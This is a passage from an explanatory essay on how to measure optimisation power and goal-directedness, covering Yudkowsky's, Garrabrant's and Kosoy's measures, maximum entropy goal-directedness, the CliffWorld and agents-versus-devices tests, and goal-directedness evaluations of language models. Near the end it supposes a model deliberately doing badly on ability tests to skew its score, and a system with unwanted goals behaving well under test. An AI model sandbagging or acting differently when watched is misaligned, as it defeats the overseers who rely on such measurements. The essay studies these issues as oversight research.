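| Zero for unchanged expected utility | OP(p, p_a, u) = 0 if E_p[u] = E_{p_a}[u] | An action that does no better or worse than the baseline scores nothing |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, p_a, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) if E_{p_a}[u] > E_{p_b}[u] | Higher expected utility means a higher score |
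| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λp_a + (1−λ)p_b, u) = λOP(p, p_a, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, p_b, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores |
| Interesting and not weird | None | The measure offers insights that expected utility doesn't, and irrelevant details don't upset it |

Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with Shannon's theory, in which each message carries a certain number of bits and the entropy of a source is the average over its messages. A measure of optimisation is convex-linear exactly when each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average over its possible outcomes.

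Yudkowsky's measure meets both invariance conditions and convex-linearity, but it fails continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility and strict monotonicity. It fails continuity because of ties. If the owner comes to like salmon more and more, pink stays at 1.58 bits until the two colours are equally good, then suddenly drops to 0.58.

### Why the first six lead back to expected utility

Proposition 1 in *Optimisation Measures* states that a measure meets the first six conditions if and only if it is the expected value of a rescaled version of u, shifted so that the baseline scores zero. The paint example shows how the proof works.

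With the baseline and the owner's utilities fixed, convex-linearity makes an action's score the probability-weighted average of the scores f(x) of its definite outcomes. An action that always gives salmon has an expected utility of 3, and so does a lottery that gives pink with probability 3/4 and grey with probability 1/4. Strict monotonicity requires the two to get the same score. If salmon scored higher, a tiny increase in the lottery's chance of pink would give the lottery the higher expected utility but still the lower score, a contradiction. If the lottery scored higher, a tiny decrease in its chance of pink would give the same contradiction.

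So f puts salmon 75% of the way from grey to pink, just as the owner does. The same argument applies to any other outcome, which means that f(x) = c·u(x) + d for some positive c. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on utility gives this step in general.) The baseline has to score zero, which fixes d at −c·E_p[u]. The measure is therefore

$$\mathrm{OP}(p,p_a,u)=c(p,u)\,\big(E_{p_a}[u]-E_p[u]\big)$$

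The factor c may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. Multiplying all utilities by 10 must divide c by 10, and adding a constant to them must leave c unchanged. Conversely, any formula of this form with a continuous, positive c meets the six conditions.

Strictly, one has to leave out utility functions that value every outcome equally. Because of invariance under scaling, repeatedly halving the utilities never changes the score, but it brings them all arbitrarily close to zero. When all the utilities are zero, every action must score zero. Continuity would then force every action to score zero under the original utilities too, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Leaving these functions out does no harm in practice, since an owner who doesn't care about the colour has no goal to measure against.

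### What the result leaves open

Calling the result an impossibility depends on the seventh condition, which has no mathematical definition. With one goal and one baseline, c is a fixed number, so the measure ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. MacDermott and his co-author call this "moderately strong evidence" that a measure meeting the first six conditions will not be interesting. They accept that a clever choice of c might still produce an interesting measure.

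That gap seems more important than they suggest. The factor c works as an exchange rate between goals, and a common scale for different goals needs a good one. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already proposed two and advised giving up on bits. The first divides the action's gain in expected utility over the baseline by the baseline's standard deviation, which gives 0.39 for always salmon and −0.20 for the coin toss. The second is the share of the possible improvement that the action achieves, which gives 0.40 and −0.20. The commenter thought that standard deviations might suit weak optimisers and the share of possible improvement might suit strong ones, which come close to the maximum.

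The two scales agree for one car but not for larger jobs. Suppose the painter always paints two cars salmon, at two separate shops, and the owner adds up the utilities. Compared with one car, the score in standard deviations rises by a factor of 1.41, the share of possible improvement stays at 0.40, and Yudkowsky's measure in bits doubles. Proposition 1 gives no reason to prefer one exchange rate to another, so choosing one requires a further condition about separate tasks. *Optimisation Measures* describes sequences of optimisation as the most interesting direction for future work, but there were no plans to continue the work.

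Another commenter doubted that any exchange rate could be fair. If one of two identical agents has an easy goal and the other an impossible one, a score based on results will be higher for the agent with the easy goal. The commenter concluded that one should use utilities only to compare agents with the same goal. The respondent conceded that comparisons between goals can be unfair, but defended invariance under rescaling for each goal separately. The two positions are compatible, but they mean that even with a well-chosen c, the score would measure how much an agent achieved, so a low score could come from a hard task as easily as from a weak agent.

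One can also reject some of the conditions. A reader of *Optimisation Measures* compared two ways to earn money: taking a menial job and successfully robbing someone at gunpoint. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to count as the greater feat of optimisation, even if the robbery is much harder. The post's defenders accepted that optimisation power could reasonably mean how difficult a result is to achieve, but they also offered the opposite intuition, that only useful optimisation deserves credit. The reader's objection has some force for a safety limit, because a system that does something difficult and useless may still have done something dangerous. In answer to a different reader, the defenders said they would keep both invariance conditions, but that zero for unchanged expected utility and strict monotonicity could probably be dropped. Dropping them would require another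 account of what the measure is for.

### Garrabrant's measure

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity instead. It starts with a notion of disturbance that doesn't depend on any goal, namely how far a distribution departs from the baseline. The optimisation power of an action is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. Using KL divergence for the disturbance, *Optimisation Measures* writes it as

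$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p,p_a,u)=\min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,E_{p_a}[u]} D(p\,\|\,p')$$

Because the measure takes a minimum, an action gets no credit for departing from the baseline more than its expected utility requires. The KL divergence from the baseline to always delivering salmon is infinite. But delivering grey with probability 1/6, salmon with probability 1/3 and pink with probability 1/2 gives the same expected utility of 3, and the divergence from the baseline to this distribution is only 0.14 bits. No distribution with an expected utility of 3 has a smaller divergence, so always delivering salmon scores 0.14 bits.

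If an action lowers expected utility, OP⁺ is zero. For these cases the post subtracts a second term, the smallest disturbance that would bring the result back to the baseline's expected utility:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{-}(p,p_a,u)=\min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,E_p[u]} D(p_a\,\|\,p')$$

The coin-tossing painter scores −0.02 bits, so both painters' scores now have the right sign. The measure doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility. According to the post's Proposition 2, it meets the first five conditions, again leaving aside an owner who values everything equally.

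A coin shows what happens without convex-linearity. Suppose the baseline is a fair coin, heads is the better outcome, and a machine raises the probability of heads to 90%. With only two outcomes, the least disturbance that does as well is the machine's own distribution, so

$$D(p\,\|\,p_a)=0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.74\ \text{bits}$$

If the machine is switched on only half the time, heads comes up 70% of the time. The score falls to 0.13 bits, whereas averaging would give 0.37. The measure therefore can't assign bits to a single toss that came up heads. MacDermott and his co-author compare this to having entropy without information, and think it won't bother people who never cared for the analogy with Shannon. They also mention a compromise that would require only convexity, meaning that a random mixture of two actions never scores more than the average of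 their scores, but they had not explored it.

Garrabrant's formula puts the baseline first in the KL divergence. Putting it second gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits, for the same machine. The difference grows as the machine becomes more reliable:

| Probability of heads | Bits with the baseline first | Bits with the baseline second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
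| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

With the baseline first, guaranteeing the best outcome scores infinity whenever a worse one is possible under the baseline. Guaranteeing heads, pink out of eight colours or a one-in-a-million result therefore all score the same. With the baseline second, these score 1, 3 and 19.9 bits, as they do under Yudkowsky's measure, so that version looks better for comparing achievements.

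A limit might need the other order, with the baseline first. The pink-car system from the first section goes wrong because it keeps working for ever smaller gains in certainty. With the baseline first, each extra nine in the coin's reliability adds about 1.66 bits to the measure, so a cap of 4 bits would stop the machine at roughly 99.9%. With the baseline second, any cap of 1 bit or more permits complete certainty. But either cap restricts only how reliable the result is, so a system could still reach 99.9% by extreme means if the list of outcomes records only heads and tails.

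The order also affects whether scores add up. Suppose the goal is to get as many heads as possible from two fair coins, and the machine raises each coin's chance of heads to 90%. With the baseline second, the score is 1.06 bits, exactly twice the score for one coin. With the baseline first, it is 1.25 bits rather than 1.47, twice the score for one coin, because a distribution that links the two coins can reach the same average number of heads with a smaller change from the baseline. Someone who wanted scores for separate tasks to add up would have a reason to change the published formula.

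### Whether optimisation needs utilities at all

Altair came to think that the search for a utility-based measure is misguided. If optimisation only means moving up an ordering, as in his draft *Introduction to optimization*, it doesn't matter how much better one state is than another. Agents need utilities because they have to choose between uncertain outcomes. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he gives the example of five states, ranked from A as the worst to E as the best. An agent may have to choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. To choose, it needs some idea of how much better E is than D. Natural selection never has to make such a choice, because mutations just occur and some of the organisms that carry them die.

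On this view, a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater optimises without being an agent. Agents are a special type of optimisation process, which is also how Dovetail classifies them. It is then not a defect that Yudkowsky's measure fails the conditions about expected utility, because those conditions concern agents. One commenter wondered whether even a ball might have something like utilities. If it ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could supply the weights. The commenter also recognised that it is circular to derive a utility function from what a system usually does and then measure the system against it.

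The 2024 post *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, written at the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that an ordering of states soon becomes insufficient when outcomes depend on chance. In its example, one agent achieves the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another achieves the second-best 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The ordering alone doesn't determine which agent optimises more strongly. One can convert ranks to bits with a baseline and average them, but that amounts to giving each state a value and maximising its expectation. This turns the ordering into a utility function, as in the three-colour example, and that function may not be one that anybody holds.

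Rankings are hard to apply when the state changes over time, even if nothing is random. If a room gets tidier, then messier, then tidier again, one has to choose when to measure it. One cannot average ranks over time, because they are not quantities. One can take the best, worst or median state, but each rewards different behaviour. Scoring the best moment favours an agent that tidies the room once and then neglects it, while scoring the worst favours one that never lets it get very messy. According to a response included with the post, one should not combine moments at all, because only the later state matters. That works for a task with a clear end, but the owner of a refrigerator or a power station cares about every hour of its operation.

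*Order-theoretic optimization*, another entry in Dovetail's glossary, partly agrees with this objection. An ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up that ordering, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically takes more structure, such as probabilities or a utility function. A limit on optimisation power requires that comparison, and it would apply to systems that choose under uncertainty. Altair's distinction is therefore enough to defend his definition of optimisation, but anyone setting a limit for an AI agent still has to decide how much better one outcome is than another.

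## Measuring behaviour when the goal is unknown

All the measures so far need someone to supply a goal, either as a ranking or as a utility function. When nobody knows the goal, an observer can look for one that the system's behaviour serves well, but such a goal always exists. Whatever a painting robot does today, a utility function can assign 1 to exactly that sequence of movements and 0 to every other sequence, and the robot has then optimised it perfectly. Assuming odd beliefs can also make behaviour look optimal. A robot that stands still all day is making the best possible choice if it wants a pink car and expects any movement to set the shop on fire.

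Yudkowsky answered Hanson's coin-flip example by saying that a goal made up after the flips doesn't help predict the next ones. This answer is weaker when applied to a policy, because the goal "do exactly what this policy does" predicts everything the system will ever do. An observer can reject that goal only for being too complicated.

### Separating what a system wants from how well it plans

The problem gets worse if the system may be bad at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

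For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and output the policy regardless. Three explanations are always available:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do | Picks the best action at each step |
| To avoid doing what they do | Picks the worst action at each step |
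| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

More observation can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows the whole policy. If an assistant tries to serve such a person, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

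Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish their goal from its exact opposite, or from having no goal at all. Suppose the shortest program that outputs a policy is 1,000 bits long. Running a planner on a reward is also a way to output the policy, so a planner and reward that produce it can't together be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The explanation that a player wants nothing and plays excellent chess by habit sounds contrived, but it consists of only the policy itself and a few bits that say to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and also adds only a few bits.

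Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to include the strength of each human bias. For example, it must account for why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation or simplicity alone. An inference method would need such "normative assumptions" too.

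The reversed goal doesn't matter if we only want to measure the strength of optimisation. A player who wants to lose but picks the worst moves for losing steers the game as strongly as one who wants to win and plans well. The fixed habit does matter, because under that explanation the same moves serve no goal. A goal-free measure therefore needs some basis for treating some systems as pursuing a goal and others as following a habit.

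### Charging for the computation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, looks for that reason in how much calculation or storage a policy needs. The rules of chess and the goal of winning are both short to state, but playing well takes either a lot of calculation or a huge table of stored moves. A goal explains a policy well if it takes much less calculation or storage to state than to achieve.

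Her definition uses a utility function U and a prior ζ, which describes what the agent believes about its environment before it observes anything. It also uses a cost C, measured in bits. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

$$C(\pi')\;\ge\;C(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g$$

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and the KL divergence penalises beliefs that depart from it. This penalty prevents anyone from encoding the policy in strange beliefs, such as the robot's fear of fire.

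Suppose the shortest policy that does as well as the observed one takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the goal and prior together take 250. Then g is 750. The length of the observed policy alone doesn't determine g, because the inequality covers every policy that does as well. If somebody found a 400-bit program that did equally well, g under this goal and prior would fall to 150.

Program length can't be the only resource counted. "Find the best policy for U and ζ" is itself a short program, so if the computation used in searching weren't counted, the total for any policy the search could find would be not much more than the total for its goal and prior. Kosoy therefore adds the time and memory that a policy uses while it runs, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which for a trained system roughly means training. She takes logarithms of the times so that searching and memorising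 add about the same number of bits. If only one sequence of 1,000 binary choices succeeds, storing it adds 1,000 bits. Searching through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences also adds 1,000 bits, because each doubling of the time adds one bit.

This answers the objection that Yudkowsky's measure gives a calculator the same score as a program that solves any logical formula. "Subtract the numbers you are shown" and "make the formula you are shown true" are both short goals. Subtraction also takes little computation, so its g is close to zero. Nobody knows a fast way to solve every formula, so the formula-solving program's g may grow with the size of the formulas.

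Kosoy points out that, for a fixed goal U and prior ζ, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with the policy as the outcome and a baseline that gives each policy a probability of 2 to the power of minus its complexity in bits. In the example, a policy drawn at random from this baseline has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of doing as well, which is 1,000 bits of optimisation. Her measure then subtracts the 250 bits for the goal and prior.

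The subtraction makes scores for different goals more comparable. Suppose a 600-bit planning program has its goal written into its code. The full program is 700 bits long with a 100-bit goal and 1,000 bits long with a 400-bit goal. If these are the shortest programs for their goals and the prior adds no bits, both score 600. Without the subtraction, the system with the longer goal would look like the stronger optimiser.

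The contrived goal "do exactly what this policy does" no longer gives a high score. Only the policy itself achieves it, which counts for 1,000 bits, but stating the goal means writing out the policy, which also takes about 1,000 bits, so the difference is roughly zero.

One reader objected that this argument seemed to imply that a policy's description could never be much longer than its goal's. A short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function that favours it, and turn that reward function back into the policy, so anything that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward function but not of others. The definition depends on whether *some* goal has a much shorter description than the policy. "Win" is such a goal for a good chess program, but there is probably none for a random-looking table of moves.

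I think this answer works against the contrived goal, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Another reader pointed out that two different utility functions can still have the same best policy. Kosoy said that she wasn't trying to find the one true utility function. She hoped to start with a policy that is optimal for an agent with limited computing power and produce one that pursues the same thing with more computing power. She conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy almost determines which behaviour would serve its goal. She later said that her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, although another version might work.

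### Limits of the definition

Kosoy also gives a version without limits on computation, which uses only Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. It avoids the problem of unlimited searching because the standard prior ζ₀ is uncomputable, so no program can find the best policy for it. A policy that no program can match has infinite g, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed. No real machine could have such a policy. Nobody could calculate g in this version either, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. For the version that accounts for computation, Kosoy leaves open how hard g would be to calculate, even given the policy's code.

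Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant. This is much more reassuring for scores in the billions than for a score of 750, because the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann note about program length in general. A regulator who capped g at 500 bits would also have to specify the language and the weights given to time and memory.

Kosoy compares her measure with an older one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a scale that could cover humans, dogs, robots and prediction programs. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. Nor can a tester explain the task to every machine. They therefore borrowed a method from animal experiments and gave the system rewards. Their measure adds up the expected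 reward V that a policy earns in every computable environment μ, with more weight on simple environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. Legg and Hutter warn that tests with rewards don't separate the ability to work out what the task is from the ability to carry it out.

The Legg–Hutter measure covers many environments but only one kind of goal, collecting the reward. It would therefore give a low score to the paint hoarder from the first section, whereas Kosoy's definition uses whichever goal fits best. The measure also depends heavily on the programming language used to weight the environments. Kosoy notes that in some languages the top-scoring agent repeats one action forever, because those languages give great weight to environments where any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

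One could instead score a system by how well it gains energy, money or other things that help with almost any goal. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would get similar scores. But an impatient agent that spends everything at once would score low, even if it optimises strongly for its immediate goal.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may treat a system as having goals if that helps them predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes the system pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence, and the other gives every available action the same probability. The score is how much better the first prediction does.

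To avoid assuming perfect competence, they build a whole family of predictions. For each expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. When there is only one decision d, made after an observation s, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β rises the best action becomes more and more probable. MEG picks the β that predicts the actual policy best and adds up the advantage over chance for all decisions:

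$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

where n is the number of available actions.

The mouse from the first section chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β is log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 nats. Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. Other mice score as follows:

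| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that worse-than-chance results could be given negative scores. For a safety measure, the unsigned version seems better, because a system that reliably works against its owner's goal can still do harm.

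The 90% mouse scores 0.53 bits (0.37 nats), the same as the coin machine with a 90% chance of heads in the version of Garrabrant's measure that puts the baseline second. The scores match because MEG for a known goal equals the smallest KL divergence from random behaviour among all policies with the same expected utility. MEG therefore doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

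The score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that faces ten separate choices and gets each one right 80% of the time scores 1.9 nats. One can read the higher score as more evidence about the same mouse, so comparisons between systems need tasks with the same number of decisions.

### A class of possible goals

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in a chosen class and keep the highest. For the mouse, the class might be all utility functions that depend only on whether it gets the cheese. Since rescaling doesn't matter, only three of these are distinct, representing wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

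The choice of class determines whether the measure is useful. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero with respect to the cheese. If the class includes utility functions over the mouse's own movements, one that rewards going left fits perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. For the same reason, every deterministic policy scores the maximum if the class is unrestricted.

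MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. For example, if a model chooses each word from a list of 50,000 and its output is deterministic, 100 words score the maximum of 1,082 nats (1,561 bits), whether they form a working computer program or repeat the same word a hundred times. MEG avoids the "every behaviour optimises something" problem only because someone excludes the system's own actions from the variables that a goal can depend on. This exclusion is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Kosoy instead penalises complicated goals, which requires no list of variables but is far harder to calculate.

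If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the distant outcome. For example, if a recommender can change next year's subscriptions only by changing its users' tastes, any steering towards subscriptions will also show up as steering of tastes. An observer can therefore sometimes measure the intermediate variable instead of waiting a year or guessing the final goal.

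### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and with probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets a reward of 10 for a step on the goal square, −10 for a step on the cliff and −1 for a step anywhere else. To handle the case where the goal is unknown, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

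In the first experiment, they made the agent's policy more and more random:

| Share of non-greedy choices | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. The cliff probably causes the large gap in the first row. For a known goal, MEG depends only on the expected reward, and a few accidental falls, at −10 each, reduce it a lot. A utility function that punishes falls less can then predict the agent's behaviour much better.

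The second experiment kept the policy optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four:

| Size of goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell, because more policies do well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of steering. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal it had received.

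In the first row, the network averaged only 34.3, although its best score should be at least about 37.8 because it should be able to represent something very close to the actual reward. The search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, and MacDermott and colleagues say that it guarantees only a lower bound. It could miss far more goals in a realistic setting than on a grid of forty squares.

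"Measuring Goal-Directedness" lists other limitations of MEG. An observer can't compute it from recordings alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment. This may take too much computing power for large problems. Describing an outcome in finer detail can change the result, and the result can be misleadingly low if the system steers towards something that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

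The score also applies only to the situations that the system meets. Two policies may differ only in one choice at the start, which takes one to a region where it acts purposefully and the other to a region where it wanders. Their scores can then be very different, although the policies are nearly the same.

### Agents and devices

MEG tests whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance does. Behaviour produced by a simple mechanism can also pass this test. For example, a toy car that turns whenever it meets a wall spends most of its time along the walls, so a utility function that rewards the squares next to them will predict its behaviour fairly well, even though "turn at walls" explains it better.

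*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system's behaviour as that of a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs, with explaining it as that of an *agent*, which picks actions that serve a goal. A falling stone is clearly a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its fall. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, as a device would, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its numerical weights.

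The test gives each explanation a prior probability of one half and updates it on the observed actions with Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front and to the last move. The agents wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the penalty in nats for each explanation, where a lower number means a better prediction:

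| Movement of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results match what most people would say. The change of balloon counts as agency only because the test allows agents to switch goals occasionally. If goals can't change, the agent explanation takes 92.1 nats and the device explanation scores better. So the classification depends on which kinds of planner the observer considers.

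The test measures confidence that a system has a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it. The direct route to a balloon favours the agent explanation by 6.9 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy route favours it by 11.5 nats, or about 98,000 to 1, because the route was longer and its balloon was harder to reach. The test also compares only the agent and device explanations, so it can favour one even when both predict poorly. For the random walk, neither explanation has a lower log loss than the 138.6 nats from guessing each of the 100 moves at random, but the test still gives the device explanation a probability of 92%.

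### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, mostly by giving the model a goal and checking how well it pursues it. A low result may then mean that the model isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by dividing what a model achieves by what it could achieve with its own abilities:

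$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full use of ability}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

R is the total reward on the task. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only with some error. Measuring a block several times gives a better estimate. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, and that it actually averages 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that is worse at measuring, and could average only 16 cm, would score 1 if it reached that average, even though its towers would be shorter.

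To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the same method for harder tasks, such as dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

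They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information, and they often took too few measurements. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, because all these models are now old and the tests excluded models that reason at length before answering, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

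Dividing by ability makes the score a fairer measure of effort but a less useful measure of influence. A weak model that does its best scores higher than a strong model that uses half its ability, even if the strong model has a far larger effect. The score is also reliable only if the model tries its best when its ability is tested. If it deliberately did badly when measuring single blocks, its estimated ability would fall and it would seem more goal-directed.

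A model may also pursue something that nobody asked for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes that it could see in full, and compared its steps with the best route. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

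The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. In other mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

The model may be pursuing keys partly for their own sake, or it may be pursuing only the goal, with a mistaken belief that it will need a key. Its steps through the maze fit both explanations, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. From this they could reconstruct a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. If a step is wrong in the real maze but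 reasonable on the model's own map, it shows a mistaken belief rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Such evidence could narrow down the explanations that fit the behaviour, but a rough map of a maze falls far short of a full account of a model's goals.

### From a measurement to a limit

Everitt and colleagues suggest using goal-directedness to monitor models during training, partly because excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for pursuing a goal by unsafe means. They note that many ethical principles call for pursuing a goal only partially, such as making money but not by fraud. Enforcing a limit requires assurance that the true value is below the cap, whereas a monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases.

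A limit needs an upper bound on the system's score that holds for the whole class of goals, but MEG's search gives only a lower bound. If the search finds a utility function that scores 40 nats, the system's score is at least 40, which is enough to raise an alarm. If it finds nothing above 5, it may have missed a goal that fits better. The only available upper bound, the score of a perfectly predictable policy, is too high to rule anything out.

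Kosoy's g can't exceed the complexity of the policy itself, counting both program length and computation, because every policy does as well as itself. This bound is enough to certify that a thermostat's g is low. But a neural network with 20 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes 80 billion bits to write down before counting computation, so the bound is almost useless to a developer. A tighter bound would require a proof that, for every goal that might explain the network's behaviour, some far less complex program does equally well.

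Even if MEG could be measured exactly, a limit that covered every goal would also restrict behaviour people want. A robot that reliably paints the right car pink has a high MEG for the colour of the car, as its owner intends. A developer could leave that variable free and cap the score for others, such as users' political opinions or the robot's access to money. The cap would also apply to a system that influences opinions only as a means to something else, because of the result about intermediate variables. But the developer has to name the variables in advance, and training a system to score low on them may lead it to work through a variable that is not on the list.

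The measurement also has to be accurate outside the test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves those goals. Its test score would then be wrong for later use, even if it was accurate for the test. Limiting such a system would require knowing what it would do in situations the test didn't include.

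## Finding optimisation in how a system responds to disturbance

Another way to look for optimisation is to push a system off course and see whether it comes back. Suppose someone takes ten tins from the paint-hoarding robot's store and finds ten new tins there the next morning. That is evidence that the robot steers towards a full store, and nobody had to state the goal first.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) calls something an *optimising system* if it tends to move from any state in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the steering, so for a house under construction it includes the builders, their food, the materials and the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

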